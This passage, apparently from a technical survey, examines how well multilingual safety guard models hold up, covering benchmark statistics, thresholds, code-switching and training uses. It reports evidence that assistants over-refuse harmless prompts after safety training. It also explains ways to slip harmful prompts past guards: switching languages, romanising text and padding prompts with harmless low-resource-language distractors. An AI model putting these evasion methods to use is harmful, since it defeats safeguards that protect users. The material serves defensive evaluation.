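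An attacker may be able to get past a guard by switching languages, even if its error rate is the same in each one. Suppose a guard misses 10% of harmful prompts in English and 10% in Hindi. If it misses the same prompts in both, translating a blocked request won't help an attacker. If it misses completely different ones, an attacker who tries both languages gets 20% of the prompts through. With 17 languages and independent errors, 83% of harmful prompts would get through in at least one language. Real errors overlap more than independent ones, so the true figure would be lower, but separate scores for each language aren't enough to calculate it.

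A test with parallel items, meaning the same items in every language, can measure this directly:

agreement = share of parallel items that get the same verdict in both languages

Agreement needs the error rates beside it, because a guard that flags everything agrees with itself perfectly.

### The main tests

Four multilingual tests appear repeatedly in papers on guards:

| Test | Contents | Languages | What it can show |
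|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts | About 29,000 prompt–response pairs translated from WildGuardMix | 17 | Both error rates on parallel items |
| RTP-LX | Toxic and harmless text adapted by professional translators | 28 | How a guard handles insults and other toxic language |
| XSafety | Prompts for testing whether assistants produce harmful answers | 10 | Mainly recall, once someone has labelled the prompts |
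| MultiJail | 315 English prompts for the same purpose, translated into nine languages | 10 | The same |

PolyGuardPrompts, the test built for PolyGuard, is used in many of the comparisons in earlier sections. Its parallel items make it the best of the four tests for measuring gaps between languages. But all its harms come from an English collection, and it includes no low-resource African or Southeast Asian language.

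The toxic items in RTP-LX include insults and slurs that contain no request. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves the test out for that reason, arguing that an insult aimed at the assistant isn't a request for harmful help. A guard built to stop dangerous requests can therefore score poorly on RTP-LX even when it applies its own policy correctly.

XSafety and MultiJail lack labels suited to guard models. They were built to test whether a prompt leads an assistant to produce something harmful, and some of the prompts are innocuous in themselves. Kumar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o label every prompt twice, once under Llama Guard 3's policy and once under Aegis's. XSafety scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same labels.

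### SingGuard's comparison

In June 2026, *SingGuard* reported results for several guards on PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX. In its loose setting, which counts "controversial" items as safe, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 0.84 on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts and 0.52 on those in RTP-LX.

The report gives accuracy, precision and recall as well as F1, and the rest follows from these. About 43% of the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts are harmful, compared with 75% in RTP-LX. The table shows the calculated error rates:

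| Guard | PolyGuardPrompts: F1 | Harmful missed (%) | Safe flagged (%) | RTP-LX: F1 | Harmful missed (%) | Safe flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.84 | 25 | 3 | 0.52 | 65 | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.88 | 13 | 9 | 0.86 | 17 | 29 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.72 | 42 | 2 | 0.45 | 71 | 4 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.80 | 21 | 15 | 0.88 | 7 | 61 |
| SingGuard 8B | 0.88 | 11 | 10 | 0.89 | 14 | 19 |
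| Flagging everything | 0.60 | 0 | 100 | 0.86 | 0 | 100 |

In the loose setting, Qwen3Guard flags about 3% of safe prompts on both tests, so the drop in F1 comes from harmful prompts it misses. In the strict setting, its F1 barely changes between the tests even though its false positive rate more than triples. On RTP-LX, its strict F1 is less than half a point higher than it would be if it flagged every prompt.

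IBM's Granite Guardian has a higher F1 on RTP-LX than either Qwen3Guard setting, but it flags 61% of the safe prompts. SingGuard, Ant Group's own model, has the best balance of errors on RTP-LX. Ant Group built SingGuard's training data partly from public safety datasets and excluded only their official test portions, so the model may have been trained on similar text.

F1 is even less informative on the responses in RTP-LX, because about 95% of them are harmful. No guard in the comparison gets a higher F1 than it would by flagging every response. Granite Guardian has the highest F1, 0.97, and flags practically every response. Qwen3Guard's strict setting scores 0.96 while flagging about 85% of the safe responses.

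### Separating language from text type and policy

The two multilingual tests contain different kinds of text and apply different policies, so the fall from 0.84 to 0.52 is not by itself evidence of a language problem.

Comparing Qwen3Guard's two settings helps to separate these effects. The difference between their miss rates is the share of harmful prompts that the guard labelled "controversial", which was 12% in PolyGuardPrompts and 48% in RTP-LX. The guard evidently detected a problem in many of the RTP-LX prompts but didn't classify them as unsafe under its own policy.

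Some of the drop occurs even in English. In the Qwen Team's own tests, its largest guard scored a loose F1 of 0.75 on RTP-LX's English prompts. This suggests that text type and policy account for the drop from 0.84 to 0.75, and that language accounts for the further drop to 0.52. The split is rough because the 0.84 is an average over 17 languages.

To isolate the effect of language, researchers should compare parallel items within one test. Kumar and colleagues report separate F1 scores for the English and multilingual parts of four tests. One of these is a translated version of OpenAI's moderation test. The table shows how many points each guard loses between the two parts, using Llama Guard's policy for the XSafety and MultiJail labels:

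| Guard | RTP-LX | OpenAI moderation test | XSafety | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 8 | 5 | 37 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 5 | 35 | 2 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 1 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| DuoGuard | 41 | 21 | 35 | 47 |

DuoGuard loses a lot on every test, so it probably has a large language gap. The other three lose between 1 and 12 points on three of the tests and more than 30 on XSafety. Because these three guards are quite different but lose about the same amount on XSafety, the test is a likely cause. For example, GPT-4o may have labelled a smaller share of the non-English prompts as harmful, which would lower F1 even if the guards made errors at the same rates. Publishing the harmful share for each language would show whether it did.

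A small gap doesn't mean a guard is good, either. Llama Guard 3 loses only 4 points on RTP-LX because it does badly in English too, with an F1 of 0.49.

XSafety and MultiJail were labelled under two policies, so they also give a rough measure of how much policy affects scores. On XSafety's English prompts, the two Llama Guard versions lost about 3 points of F1 when the labels followed Aegis's policy instead of Llama Guard's, while every other guard gained. For most guards the change was under 5 points, much smaller than the XSafety language gap. This may understate the effect of policy, since GPT-4o produced both sets of labels and the two policies overlap heavily.

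Inconsistent labels limit how well a model can score, so label quality can reverse the expected ranking of languages. Mustafa and Wu describe a hate speech competition in Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English. Bodo has the least text available of the four, yet the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo and 0.81 in English. The organisers attribute this partly to the quality of the Bodo labels. Agreement between annotators was 0.63 for Bodo and 0.37 for English, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

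### Wrong labels

Some of a guard's apparent errors are mistakes in the test. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that when Astroware reviewed 1,420 failures by its own guard on English tests, 51.5% were mislabelled items, 45.6% were real errors and 2.9% were too ambiguous to decide.

Astroware judged the label wrong for 77% of the "harmful" prompts its guard had missed but only 3% of the "safe" prompts it had flagged. The prompts it considered safe despite a "harmful" label include requests for a joke about men, a plan for world domination and 20 paraphrases of "I hate you".

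After the corrections, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%. A few wrong labels can have this large an effect because a good guard lets most safe prompts through, and each one with a "harmful" label then counts as a miss. If e is the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong,

measured miss rate = (1 − e) × true miss rate + e × (1 − false positive rate)

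With true error rates of about 3%, an e of only 7% raises the measured miss rate to nearly 10%.

However, the review was not neutral. Astroware judged the labels by its own policy, and an operator that bans demeaning jokes would side with some of the original labels. The company also reviewed only failures, which can only improve the score. If a test wrongly labels a prompt safe and the guard also lets it through, the prompt counts as a success and isn't reviewed. The report calls its corrected figures conservative because ambiguous and unreviewed cases still count as errors, but it doesn't account for errors counted as successes. Astroware corrected only its own guard's results, so its corrected F1 of 0.95 isn't comparable with other guards' uncorrected scores.

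In a fairer review, people who don't work for the guard's maker would apply the test's written policy to a random sample of all the items, without seeing the guard's verdict or the original label.

Label errors distort comparisons between languages less than they distort the miss rates themselves. In a parallel test with labels copied from English, a wrong label is wrong in all 17 languages and raises the measured miss rate by a similar amount in each.

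### Wrong translations

Translation errors affect some languages more than others, so they can create a false gap in accuracy between languages. If translation turns a harmful prompt into a harmless one, the copied label becomes wrong in that language only, and the formula for wrong labels applies there. Suppose translation softens 6.7% of harmful prompts in this way, the rate in the independent labelling experiment described earlier. A guard that misses 10% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would then appear to miss 15% of harmful prompts in the translated language, with the extra 5 points due entirely to wrong labels.

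Translation quality depends heavily on the method. For LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety test, a language model adapted machine translations and people then refined them. Mustafa and Wu report that this reduced the share of faulty translations from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. Not every fault changes the safety label, but a 5-point accuracy gap measured on unchecked Bengali translations wouldn't be convincing.

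### Sampling error

Even perfectly labelled tests have random error. For a miss rate m measured on n harmful items, the 95% margin is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

PolyGuardPrompts has roughly 750 harmful prompts per language, so a measured miss rate of 10% has a margin of about 2 points either way. It has fewer than 300 harmful responses per language, which widens the margin to 3.5 points. MultiJail's 315 prompts per language give a margin of about 3.3 points. Many published leads of one or two points on these tests could therefore be due to chance.

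Parallel items make comparisons between languages more precise. Suppose a guard misses 75 of 750 harmful prompts in English and 90 in Hindi, a difference of 2 points. If the two sets of prompts were unrelated, the margin on that difference would be 3.2 points, so there might be no real gap. Now suppose the prompts are parallel, and the guard misses 15 only in English and 30 only in Hindi. The margin shrinks to

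1.96 × √(15 + 30 − (30 − 15)² / 750) / 750 ≈ 1.7 points

and the gap is probably real. The calculation needs the verdict on each item, which researchers should publish along with the averages.

The language with the worst measured accuracy in a long list also tends to look worse than it is. If a guard's true miss rate were 10% in all 17 languages and the errors were independent, the highest measured rate would typically be about 12%. Retesting that language on new items helps show whether the guard really does worse on it.

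### Why a threshold set in English can fail elsewhere

A guard may rank prompts well in another language and still make many errors there, because its scores are higher or lower overall. Suppose a guard's raw scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the guard flags anything above zero:

| Language | Average score, harmful | Average score, safe | Harmful missed (%) | Safe flagged (%) |
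|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | −2 | 9 | 9 |
| Language A | 1 | −3 | 25 | 2 |
| Language B | 1 | −1 | 25 | 25 |

In language A, every score is one point lower than in English, so moving the threshold from 0 to −1 restores the English error rates. In language B, the harmful and safe scores are closer together, and reducing both error rates to 9% would require a better guard because no threshold can do it.

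The area under the precision–recall curve is the same for English and language A, so an operator can't tell from it that the English threshold fails in language A.

The clearest recent evidence on thresholds across languages comes from general classifiers, not guards. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that receive a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer. Software can act on an answer automatically if its probability is above a threshold and send the rest to a person. Brom chose a threshold for one such model, Jev, so that at least 95% of its automatic decisions in English would be right. The same threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other locales (languages as used in particular regions). Ordinary typing errors also caused thresholds set on clean text to miss their accuracy targets.

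English is Jev's main training language, and a guard trained evenly on many languages might do better. A guard also has to control two kinds of error, whereas Brom's guarantee covers overall accuracy among the automatic decisions. But guards use thresholds in the same way, so a threshold set for English may not work in other languages.

Setting a new threshold doesn't always solve the problem. Brom cites Fadli and colleagues (2026), who tested Jev on Indonesian regional languages. Jev's calibration error did not grow, but its confidence became a less reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. This resembles language B, where moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other.

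The method of choosing a threshold also affects whether it meets the target on new data. In Brom's evaluations, thresholds picked to just meet the target on a labelled sample missed it on the test data in 147 of 190 cases, even though the calibration and test data were of the same kind. A stricter method, Learn then Test, accepts a threshold only if the sample gives strong statistical evidence that it meets the target, and its thresholds met the target in all 190 cases. On items from outside the original data, Learn then Test also failed in some cases, so the sample has to resemble the real traffic.

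Suppose an operator wants a guard to flag at most 5% of safe messages in Thai and has 400 labelled safe messages. A threshold that flags 20 of them meets the target on the sample, but the true rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, the operator needs a threshold that flags no more than 12. Trying many thresholds on the same messages makes the best one look better than it is, so the operator should check the final choice on new messages.

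### Does the language of the policy matter?

Generative guards usually read their policy in English, even when the text they check is in another language. An operator in Thailand whose rules are in Thai can give the guard the original or an English translation. The guard may apply the Thai version less accurately, but the translation may change what a rule covers.

There seems to be no published test that changes only the language of the policy. Tests that change its rules suggest that guards follow written policies imperfectly. *SingGuard* describes 2,000 test examples in which the researchers added or removed rules. When a new rule made previously acceptable content unsafe, the guard applied it 57% of the time in its slow, step-by-step mode, compared with 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. The results aren't broken down by language.

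A direct test of whether the policy's language affects verdicts would run the guard on the same Thai and English texts twice, once with the policy in Thai and once with it in English, and count how many verdicts change. It would also need a second English wording of the policy, because rewording alone can change verdicts. If translating the policy changed 8% of verdicts and rewording it changed 6%, the language would account for little of the change.

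### Languages and harms that tests leave out

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 multilingual or single-language tests published between 2019 and 2026, of which 27 measure safety and the rest general ability. They scored each on nine aspects of its design, such as whether native speakers wrote the data. The scores are approximate because when the second author rescored a sample, the two scores matched exactly only 51% of the time, though they rarely differed by more than one step on a three-step scale.

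Only 7 of the 27 safety tests focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 tests of general ability. Researchers therefore already have ways to collect native data in these languages, but have seldom used them for safety. The review found that tests largely leave out the languages of Central Asia, much of sub-Saharan Africa and the Indigenous peoples of the Americas. In addition, 18 of the 27 safety tests make no real provision for dialects or mixed-language text.

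Even when a language has a safety test, the test can omit some local harms. IndoSafety, a test for Indonesia, adds seven local categories, including regional separatism and misrepresentation of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. The MLCommons and Llama Guard taxonomies don't include these categories. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, documents hate speech tied to local politics.

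Only five of the 27 safety tests measure over-blocking systematically, and seven don't address it at all. One of the five measured it for filters that block text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the theory that attacks look unusual. These filters, which are cruder than guard models, blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries.

The tests also provide little evidence about live use. Only one of the 27, S-Eval, reports validation in a production setting. Thirty-four of all 37 cover only text, although people also speak to assistants and send them images.

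### A minimal test protocol

An operator could use the following procedure to check whether a guard works in its users' languages. The sample sizes are a compromise between cost and precision.

1. Write down the policy, with examples of borderline cases, and list the languages that appear in real traffic. Include informal spellings and scripts that people actually use.
2. Build a parallel set of about 400 harmful and 400 safe prompts. Pair many of the harmful prompts with safe ones on the same topic. Native speakers should correct each translation, and other native speakers should label it without seeing the English.
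3. Have native speakers write another 100 harmful and 100 safe prompts per language, covering local harms and slang. Report these results separately, since the prompts aren't parallel.
4. Label at least 300 randomly chosen real messages per language, with users' privacy protected. If 299 safe messages produce no false alarm, the operator can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%.
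5. Choose the threshold for each language on separate labelled data, leaving a margin for sampling error. Then fix it before running the test.
6. For each language, report the miss rate and false positive rate with their margins. Beside the averages, give the worst language for each error and the share of parallel prompts whose verdict differs from English. If the report includes F1, it should also give the harmful share and the F1 from flagging everything.
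7. Recheck the labels on a random sample that includes the guard's successes as well as its failures.
8. If the guard also checks responses, repeat the procedure on prompt–response pairs, with enough harmful responses in every language.
9. Run the test again whenever the guard, the policy or the threshold changes.

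## Text that mixes or switches languages

Most tests of guard models use one language per message, but many bilingual people mix languages within a message. Singlish, the mixed English of Singapore, is one example. Many people also romanise their language, typing it in Latin letters instead of its own script. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bangla speakers both mix languages and romanise online. A user might also ask a question in Bangla and follow up in English.

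Code-switching is the use of two or more languages within one message or conversation. It can change how a guard model classifies text, even though most people who do it aren't trying to get past a filter.

### What goes wrong inside the guard

An operator that translates messages before classifying them must first detect the language. Detectors usually assign one language to each message, so part of a mixed message is translated from the wrong language. Translating each part separately avoids this but can lose context. For example, the "it" in "How do I get rid of it?" could be a stain or a body, depending on the sentence before.

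A guard that reads the original text has trouble with unfamiliar spellings. Its underlying model may have learned from plenty of text in Bangla script but little romanised Bangla, so it breaks romanised words into fragments, as it does with words in low-resource languages. Romanised Bangla has no standard spelling, and it merges sounds that the Bangla alphabet distinguishes, such as long and short vowels.

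Translated training data adds to the problem because each example is normally in a single language. A guard trained on such data has few examples of mixed text, such as a Hindi sentence with English nouns. If most of those examples are harmful, the guard could also learn to treat mixing itself as a sign of harm, as Astroware's early guard did with Chinese script.

### Mixed text usually scores between English and translated text

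Kumar and colleagues tested PolyGuard and other guards on two mixed-language sets. CSRT contains red-teaming prompts, which are designed to test safety measures, and some versions combine as many as ten languages. The other set is a mixed-language version of Aegis, which also exists in English and in full translation. The table shows F1 scores, with CSRT labeled according to Llama Guard's policy. MD-Judge is a guard trained mainly on English.

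| Guard | CSRT, English | CSRT, mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, mixed | Aegis, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B (Qwen2.5) | 94.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 83.0 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 94.4 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 80.3 | 72.9 |
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 74.1 | 42.5 |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 52.8 | 83.4 | 73.5 | 59.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 66.9 | 62.2 |
| Google's service | 83.1 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 72.9 | 73.6 |

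The paper seems to have swapped two of DuoGuard's CSRT scores, and the table corrects for this.

On CSRT, PolyGuard's score drops only from 94.1 in English to 88.6 on mixed-language text, but the highest miss rate consistent with those scores nearly doubles, from 11% to 21%. For MD-Judge, that upper limit rises from 16% to 67%. Llama Guard 3's score hardly changes, but its English score is the lowest in the table.

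On Aegis, 10 of the 11 guards tested scored higher on mixed text than on fully translated text. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar pattern on CSRT. MD-Judge scored 37.1 on prompts entirely in other languages and 49.6 on mixed ones, though Llama Guard 3 did slightly worse on the mixed prompts.

English words left in the text could explain this. Suppose a guard scores a text from its vector, and the vector of a mixed sentence lies between those of its English and translated versions. If λ is the weight of the English part, then

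score of mixed text ≈ λ × score in English + (1 − λ) × score in translation

A guard that detects harm in English but not in Thai would therefore recover some of its accuracy when part of a Thai sentence is in English. Llama Guard 3's accuracy would change little because its scores in English and other languages are close. MD-Judge would do worse on CSRT than on mixed Aegis if the CSRT prompts contain less English. Neither paper reports how much English the mixed texts contain.

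The Bangla results don't fit this explanation well. Kabir and colleagues replaced about 40% of the words in Bangla prompts with English, Hindi or Urdu words, then had six general-purpose language models classify them. The average F1 fell by 2.6 points with English words, 2.2 with Hindi and 1.8 with Urdu, so English gave no advantage. But software chose the words at random and ignored grammar, which could have cancelled any benefit. English words probably help only when they carry the meaning needed to classify the prompt.

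### MrGuard's tests

Yang and colleagues tested MrGuard, which explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, on prompts that mix English with one other language. They consider this more realistic than mixing ten. In a separate test, they added harmless text in another language, which they call a low-resource distractor, to harmful prompts. The table gives F1 on MultiJail:

| Guard | English | Mixed with English | Average across languages | The same, with distractors |
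|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 98.2 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 92.4 |
| GuardReasoner | 95.4 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.8 |
| WildGuard | 95.2 | 81.8 | 62.8 | 45.6 |
| DuoGuard | 90.6 | 71.2 | 51.9 | 0.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.7 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 8.7 |

Every guard scored at least as high on mixed text as on its average across languages, which fits the results on Aegis.

Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes guards more robust. Comparing GuardReasoner with Aegis 2.0 offers some support, since both use closely related Llama models and only English training data. GuardReasoner, which writes explanations, lost 2 points on text that mixes languages, while Aegis 2.0 lost 41. But GuardReasoner also had about four times as much training data, which may explain part of the gap.

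The distractors hurt performance far more than mixing languages did. Llama Guard 3's score implies that it caught only about 5% of harmful prompts. MrGuard's miss rate roughly doubled, from 7% to 14%, and on XSafety it rose from about 12% to 32%.

These results don't show that the second language caused the guards to fail. Yang and colleagues didn't test the same harmless text in English, so the guards might have failed because only one part of a long message was harmful. Both tests also count every prompt as harmful, so they don't measure over-blocking.

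### Romanised text can be harder than mixed text

Kabir and colleagues compared three versions of the same 2,049 prompts: in Bangla script, with words from another language mixed in, and romanised. Their "severe" prompts ask for high-risk help, for example with violent crime. The error rates below are percentages:

| Guard | Severe missed: Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised | Safe flagged: Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
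|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 16.2 | 18.6 | 44.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| IndicGuard | 16.4 | 18.4 | 51.5 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 36.5 | 40.7 | 36.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 19.8 |

Mixing languages raised the miss rates by only 2 to 4 points. Romanisation nearly tripled PolyGuard's miss rate and more than tripled IndicGuard's, although IndicGuard's training data includes Bangla. Llama Guard 3 caught about as many severe prompts as before, but it flagged 20 times as many safe ones.

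Software produced the mixed and romanised versions, and nobody checked them by hand. The mixed prompts keep most of their words in Bangla script, but people often mix and romanise at the same time. The small effect of mixing may therefore not apply to everyday messages. The false positive rates are probably too low, because 576 of the 698 safe prompts are product complaints written from templates.

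Harmless text was the main problem in a test with romanised Tamil mixed into English. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) trained a hate speech detector on English and tested it on 3,017 texts in English, Tamil and a mixture of the two. The system allows texts that score below 0.031, flags those above 0.80, and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

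| Version and review rule | Hateful texts allowed (%) | Harmless texts flagged (%) | All texts sent to review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Mixed | 1.1 | 10.4 | 29.7 |
| Tamil | 0.9 | 6.0 | 63.7 |
| Mixed, reviewing low-confidence cases | 1.6 | 3.2 | 41.7 |
| Mixed, reviewing disagreements | 0.3 | 4.6 | 35.5 |

Mixing languages changed what the system did with 27% of the texts. For example, it allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged the mixed version. It allowed less hate speech in mixed text, though not necessarily because it interpreted that text more accurately. The system automatically allows only texts that score almost zero, so any uncertainty about unfamiliar wording sends a text to a reviewer.

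Whether the errors are mostly missed harmful texts or flagged harmless ones depends on the detector and its thresholds. Another detector in the same study flagged 2.9% of harmless texts in English but 43.6% in the mixed-language version.

### When the assistant is affected too

The same change in wording can make the assistant's own safety training less effective. Kabir and colleagues gave the unsafe prompts to six assistants and used language models to judge the answers. On average, the judges rated 78.3% of answers appropriate for prompts in Bangla script, 77.0% for mixed prompts and 68.0% for romanised ones.

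Two of the assistants complied with fewer harmful requests when the text was romanised, apparently because they often failed to understand it. The other four still understood romanised text, and without a guard they complied on average with 36% of harmful and severe requests in Bangla script and 41% in romanised form. Filtering the prompts with PolyGuard reduced these rates to 19% and 27%, so the filter was less effective on romanised text.

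The exact compliance rates are uncertain because the two main judges agreed on only 48.2% of answers when deciding whether an assistant had complied, and a third model settled the disagreements. The comparison between scripts is more reliable because the same judges assessed both.

### What defenders can do

Training on the forms that people use has the clearest measured benefit. Kabir and colleagues trained a 237-million-parameter encoder, BanglaShield, on each form separately and then on all three. The table shows F1 averaged over four severity levels:

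| Training text | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed text | Tested on romanised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Training on Bangla script transferred fairly well to mixed text but poorly to romanised text. Adding mixed and romanised versions of the same prompts fixed this without lowering the score on Bangla script.

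These scores probably overstate how well BanglaShield would work in use, because the same software made the training and test versions. The guard also classified every product complaint correctly, which makes its false positive rate look very low. Judging by the published scores, it flagged about 17 of the other 122 safe prompts in Bangla script (14%) and 24 in romanised form (20%). A developer should include real messages, both harmful and harmless, from people who mix languages.

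Kumar and colleagues say that adding real conversations to PolyGuard's training data made it more robust to mixed-language text. However, the averages they give for that comparison don't include the mixed-language tests.

Another option is to detect mixed messages and translate them piece by piece, as X-Guard does. Upadhayay and Behzadan tested it on 100 messages, half of them harmful, that each combined questions in several languages. X-Guard classified 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. Flagging nothing would have scored 50%. The sample is small, Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support any of the five languages used, and X-Guard's detector is designed to find this particular kind of message. The result is weak evidence of how well either model handles ordinary sentences that switch language halfway through.

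Operators can also send doubtful cases to human reviewers. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tested this by sending a text to review whenever the system treated its English and mixed versions differently. This reduced both kinds of automatic error on mixed text (last row of their results above), but reviewers had to read 35.5% of the texts. A real system would probably do worse because it wouldn't have the English original and would need to translate the message first. The researchers also warn that people who mix languages more often could face more scrutiny and longer delays.

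An operator could instead send text in an unidentified language or spelling to a stronger guard. None of these studies tested such a system, but the Bangla results suggest how well it might work. On romanised Bangla, Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model, missed 49.1% of all unsafe prompts, including insults, while PolyGuard missed 60.4%. In Bangla script, PolyGuard did better, missing 32.7% to Gemma's 47.4%. Sending only romanised text to Gemma would therefore help somewhat, but Gemma would still miss about half of the unsafe romanised prompts. Command A+, another general-purpose model, missed 87.8% of them, so the operator needs to test the second guard on romanised text before relying on it.

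When users change language between turns, the guard should receive the earlier turns as well as the latest message, because a follow-up such as "and how much would I need?" is impossible to judge alone. None of these studies measures whether giving a guard the whole conversation improves its accuracy after a switch. The extra context could also cause errors, since some agent guards changed their verdicts when the user's request and the rest of the record were in different languages.

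Checking the response would help less if the assistant copied the user's mix of languages or romanised spelling. The tests in this section cover only prompt filters and hate speech detectors, so they don't measure how much a response guard helps in mixed-language conversations.

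## Using guards to filter data and reward models

Developers also use guard models while training an assistant. A guard can remove harmful text from the training data, choose or label examples for safety fine-tuning, or score the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A false positive during training can change how the assistant answers everyone who writes in the affected language, whereas one in live filtering blocks a single message.

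### Removing harmful text before training

Suppose a developer filters 10,000 harmless and 500 harmful texts in each of two languages, using a guard that is less accurate in Hindi (all figures are invented):

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |
| Harmless texts kept | 9,500 | 6,000 |
| Harmful texts kept | 50 | 150 |
| Harmful share after filtering | 0.5% | 2.4% |

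The English and Hindi collections both started out 4.8% harmful. Filtering removes 40% of the harmless Hindi text, and the share of harmful text that remains is still more than four times as high in Hindi as in English. The losses would also be uneven across topics. A guard is more likely to flag a news report about a murder or a page about drug doses than a recipe, so the assistant would have less Hindi text about crime and medicine to learn from.

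The best-documented multilingual example is Apertus, an open Swiss language model trained on text in 1,811 languages. According to *Apertus* (2025), its developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. Each is a small network that scores vectors from XLM-R, the text model that CREST is built on. The developers then removed the highest-scoring 5% of web documents in each language.

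Removing a fixed 5% of each language's documents prevents the imbalance in the table. It also corrects for a classifier that gives higher scores to all text in one language. But it assumes that the languages contain similar proportions of toxic text. If 1% of a language's documents are toxic, at least four-fifths of what the filter removes is harmless. If 8% are toxic, the filter leaves in toxic documents that make up at least 3% of the original collection.

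The Apertus developers applied no quality or toxicity filter to languages outside the 20 with the most text, because the supply of web text drops off quickly after those. Any harmful text in the remaining languages therefore stays in the data. Skipping the filter may still be the better choice where a classifier would discard a lot of harmless text from a small collection.

### Choosing examples for safety fine-tuning

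Safety fine-tuning often uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) trained models on such pairs in 12 European languages. Training on English pairs alone didn't make the models safe in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Developers therefore need labelled pairs in many languages, and a guard can label them cheaply.

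The model being trained then learns the guard's errors. Suppose a harmless prompt has two candidate answers, a helpful reply and a refusal. If the guard wrongly flags the reply, the refusal becomes the preferred answer. At the error rates above, this would happen in 5% of such English pairs and 40% of such Hindi pairs.

Neuwinger and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B to write multilingual training prompts and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to decide which to keep. A third model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, judged how assistants responded to the finished prompts. The two GPT-OSS models are closely related, so they may make the same mistakes, but neither judged text it had written.

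The harmless prompts also fall into two kinds. An assistant can answer 186,639 of them fully, while the other 20,528 need a useful answer that leaves out some harmful details. Keeping the second kind in the training data gives the assistant examples between full compliance and refusal, which a guard that only labels prompts "safe" or "unsafe" can't identify.

Safety training with too few harmless examples can teach an assistant to refuse harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues compared the original 8-billion-parameter Apertus assistant with version 1.5. On translated harmful prompts, the attack success rate fell from 10.1% to 1.9%, but refusals of the matching harmless prompts rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. Some of those refusals may be justified, since experts agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of any particular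 change in training.

### One guard's judgments in the next guard's data

Joshi and colleagues filtered the data for NVIDIA's multilingual guard by keeping a translated example only if the company's earlier English guard gave the original and the back-translation the same label.

This check keeps an example if the old guard gives both versions the same label, even if it misses the harm in both. The example keeps its original, correct label, so the check doesn't copy the old guard's errors directly. The check mostly removes borderline examples, because a small change in wording can push a score from 0.55 to 0.45 and change the label, while a drop from 0.95 to 0.85 leaves the label the same. The new guard is therefore trained on fewer of the cases that are hardest to judge.

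The old guard had more influence on the culturally adapted examples because it was one of the four models that voted on their labels, along with PolyGuard and two general models. If all four models miss the same kind of harmful content, the vote removes correctly labelled examples that could have taught the new guard to detect it.

Errors can pass from one guard to the next through training data. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o helped label PolyGuard's training data, PolyGuard helped select CultureGuard's, and IndicGuard extended the CultureGuard data to ten more languages. Agreement between these guards is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between guards with unrelated training data.

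### Qwen3Guard as a reward

In an experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 4-billion-parameter guard scored the answers of Qwen3-4B, an assistant that can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first. The training prompts were all harmful, and some were phrased as jailbreaks. The assistant wrote eight answers to each prompt. The Qwen Team dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because the assistant can't learn from comparing answers that get the same verdict.

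The team tried two rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if the guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A "Controversial" label counted as not safe.

The hybrid reward added WorldPM, a model that scores helpfulness:

- if the guard finds the reasoning or answer unsafe, the reward is the helpfulness score or −10, whichever is lower;
- if the answer is a refusal, it is the helpfulness score or −5, whichever is lower;
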